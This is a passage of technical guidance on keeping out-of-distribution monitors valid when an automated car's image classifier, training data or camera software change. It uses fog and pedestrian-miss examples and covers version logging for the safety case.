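| Training data changed and classifier retrained | measure again | keep | recalculate | rebuild and retest |
| Camera or image processing changed | measure on new recordings | calculate for the new recordings | recalculate | rebuild and retest |
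| Only the alarm threshold changed | keep | keep | keep | retest errors on accepted images, coverage and delay |

Retraining changes what a neuron's values mean, so the manufacturer can't compare road histograms from the old network with test histograms from the new one. It can also change how well a detector works. Henriksson and his colleagues found that out-of-distribution detectors performed differently at different stages of the classifier's training. A detector that worked with the old network may therefore need a new threshold, even if its own code hasn't changed.

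New training data can also turn off a warning before the classifier is ready. Suppose the manufacturer adds 2,000 foggy images. A detector that compares images with the training data no longer flags fog as unfamiliar, so the car stops slowing down for it. If the retrained classifier still misses 8% of pedestrians in fog, the update has made the car more dangerous. The manufacturer should keep the car slowing down in fog until the new classifier has passed its tests in those conditions.

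Testers can run the updated network on old recordings without relabeling them, provided the manufacturer has not used those recordings for training, to guide the retraining or to choose between versions. They should compare individual encounters as well as totals. If the old and new networks each miss 4 of 1,000 pedestrians, with no overlap, the update has introduced four new failures even though the overall miss rate is unchanged.

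Hodge and colleagues recommend preparing an update strategy along with the monitoring system. The strategy covers what to do immediately after an alarm, how to assess the alarm's importance, and how to correct its cause. The manufacturer also has to keep the safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use. Each monitoring record should therefore include the versions of the classifier, the detector and the camera software. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the updated detection system or which cars had it.
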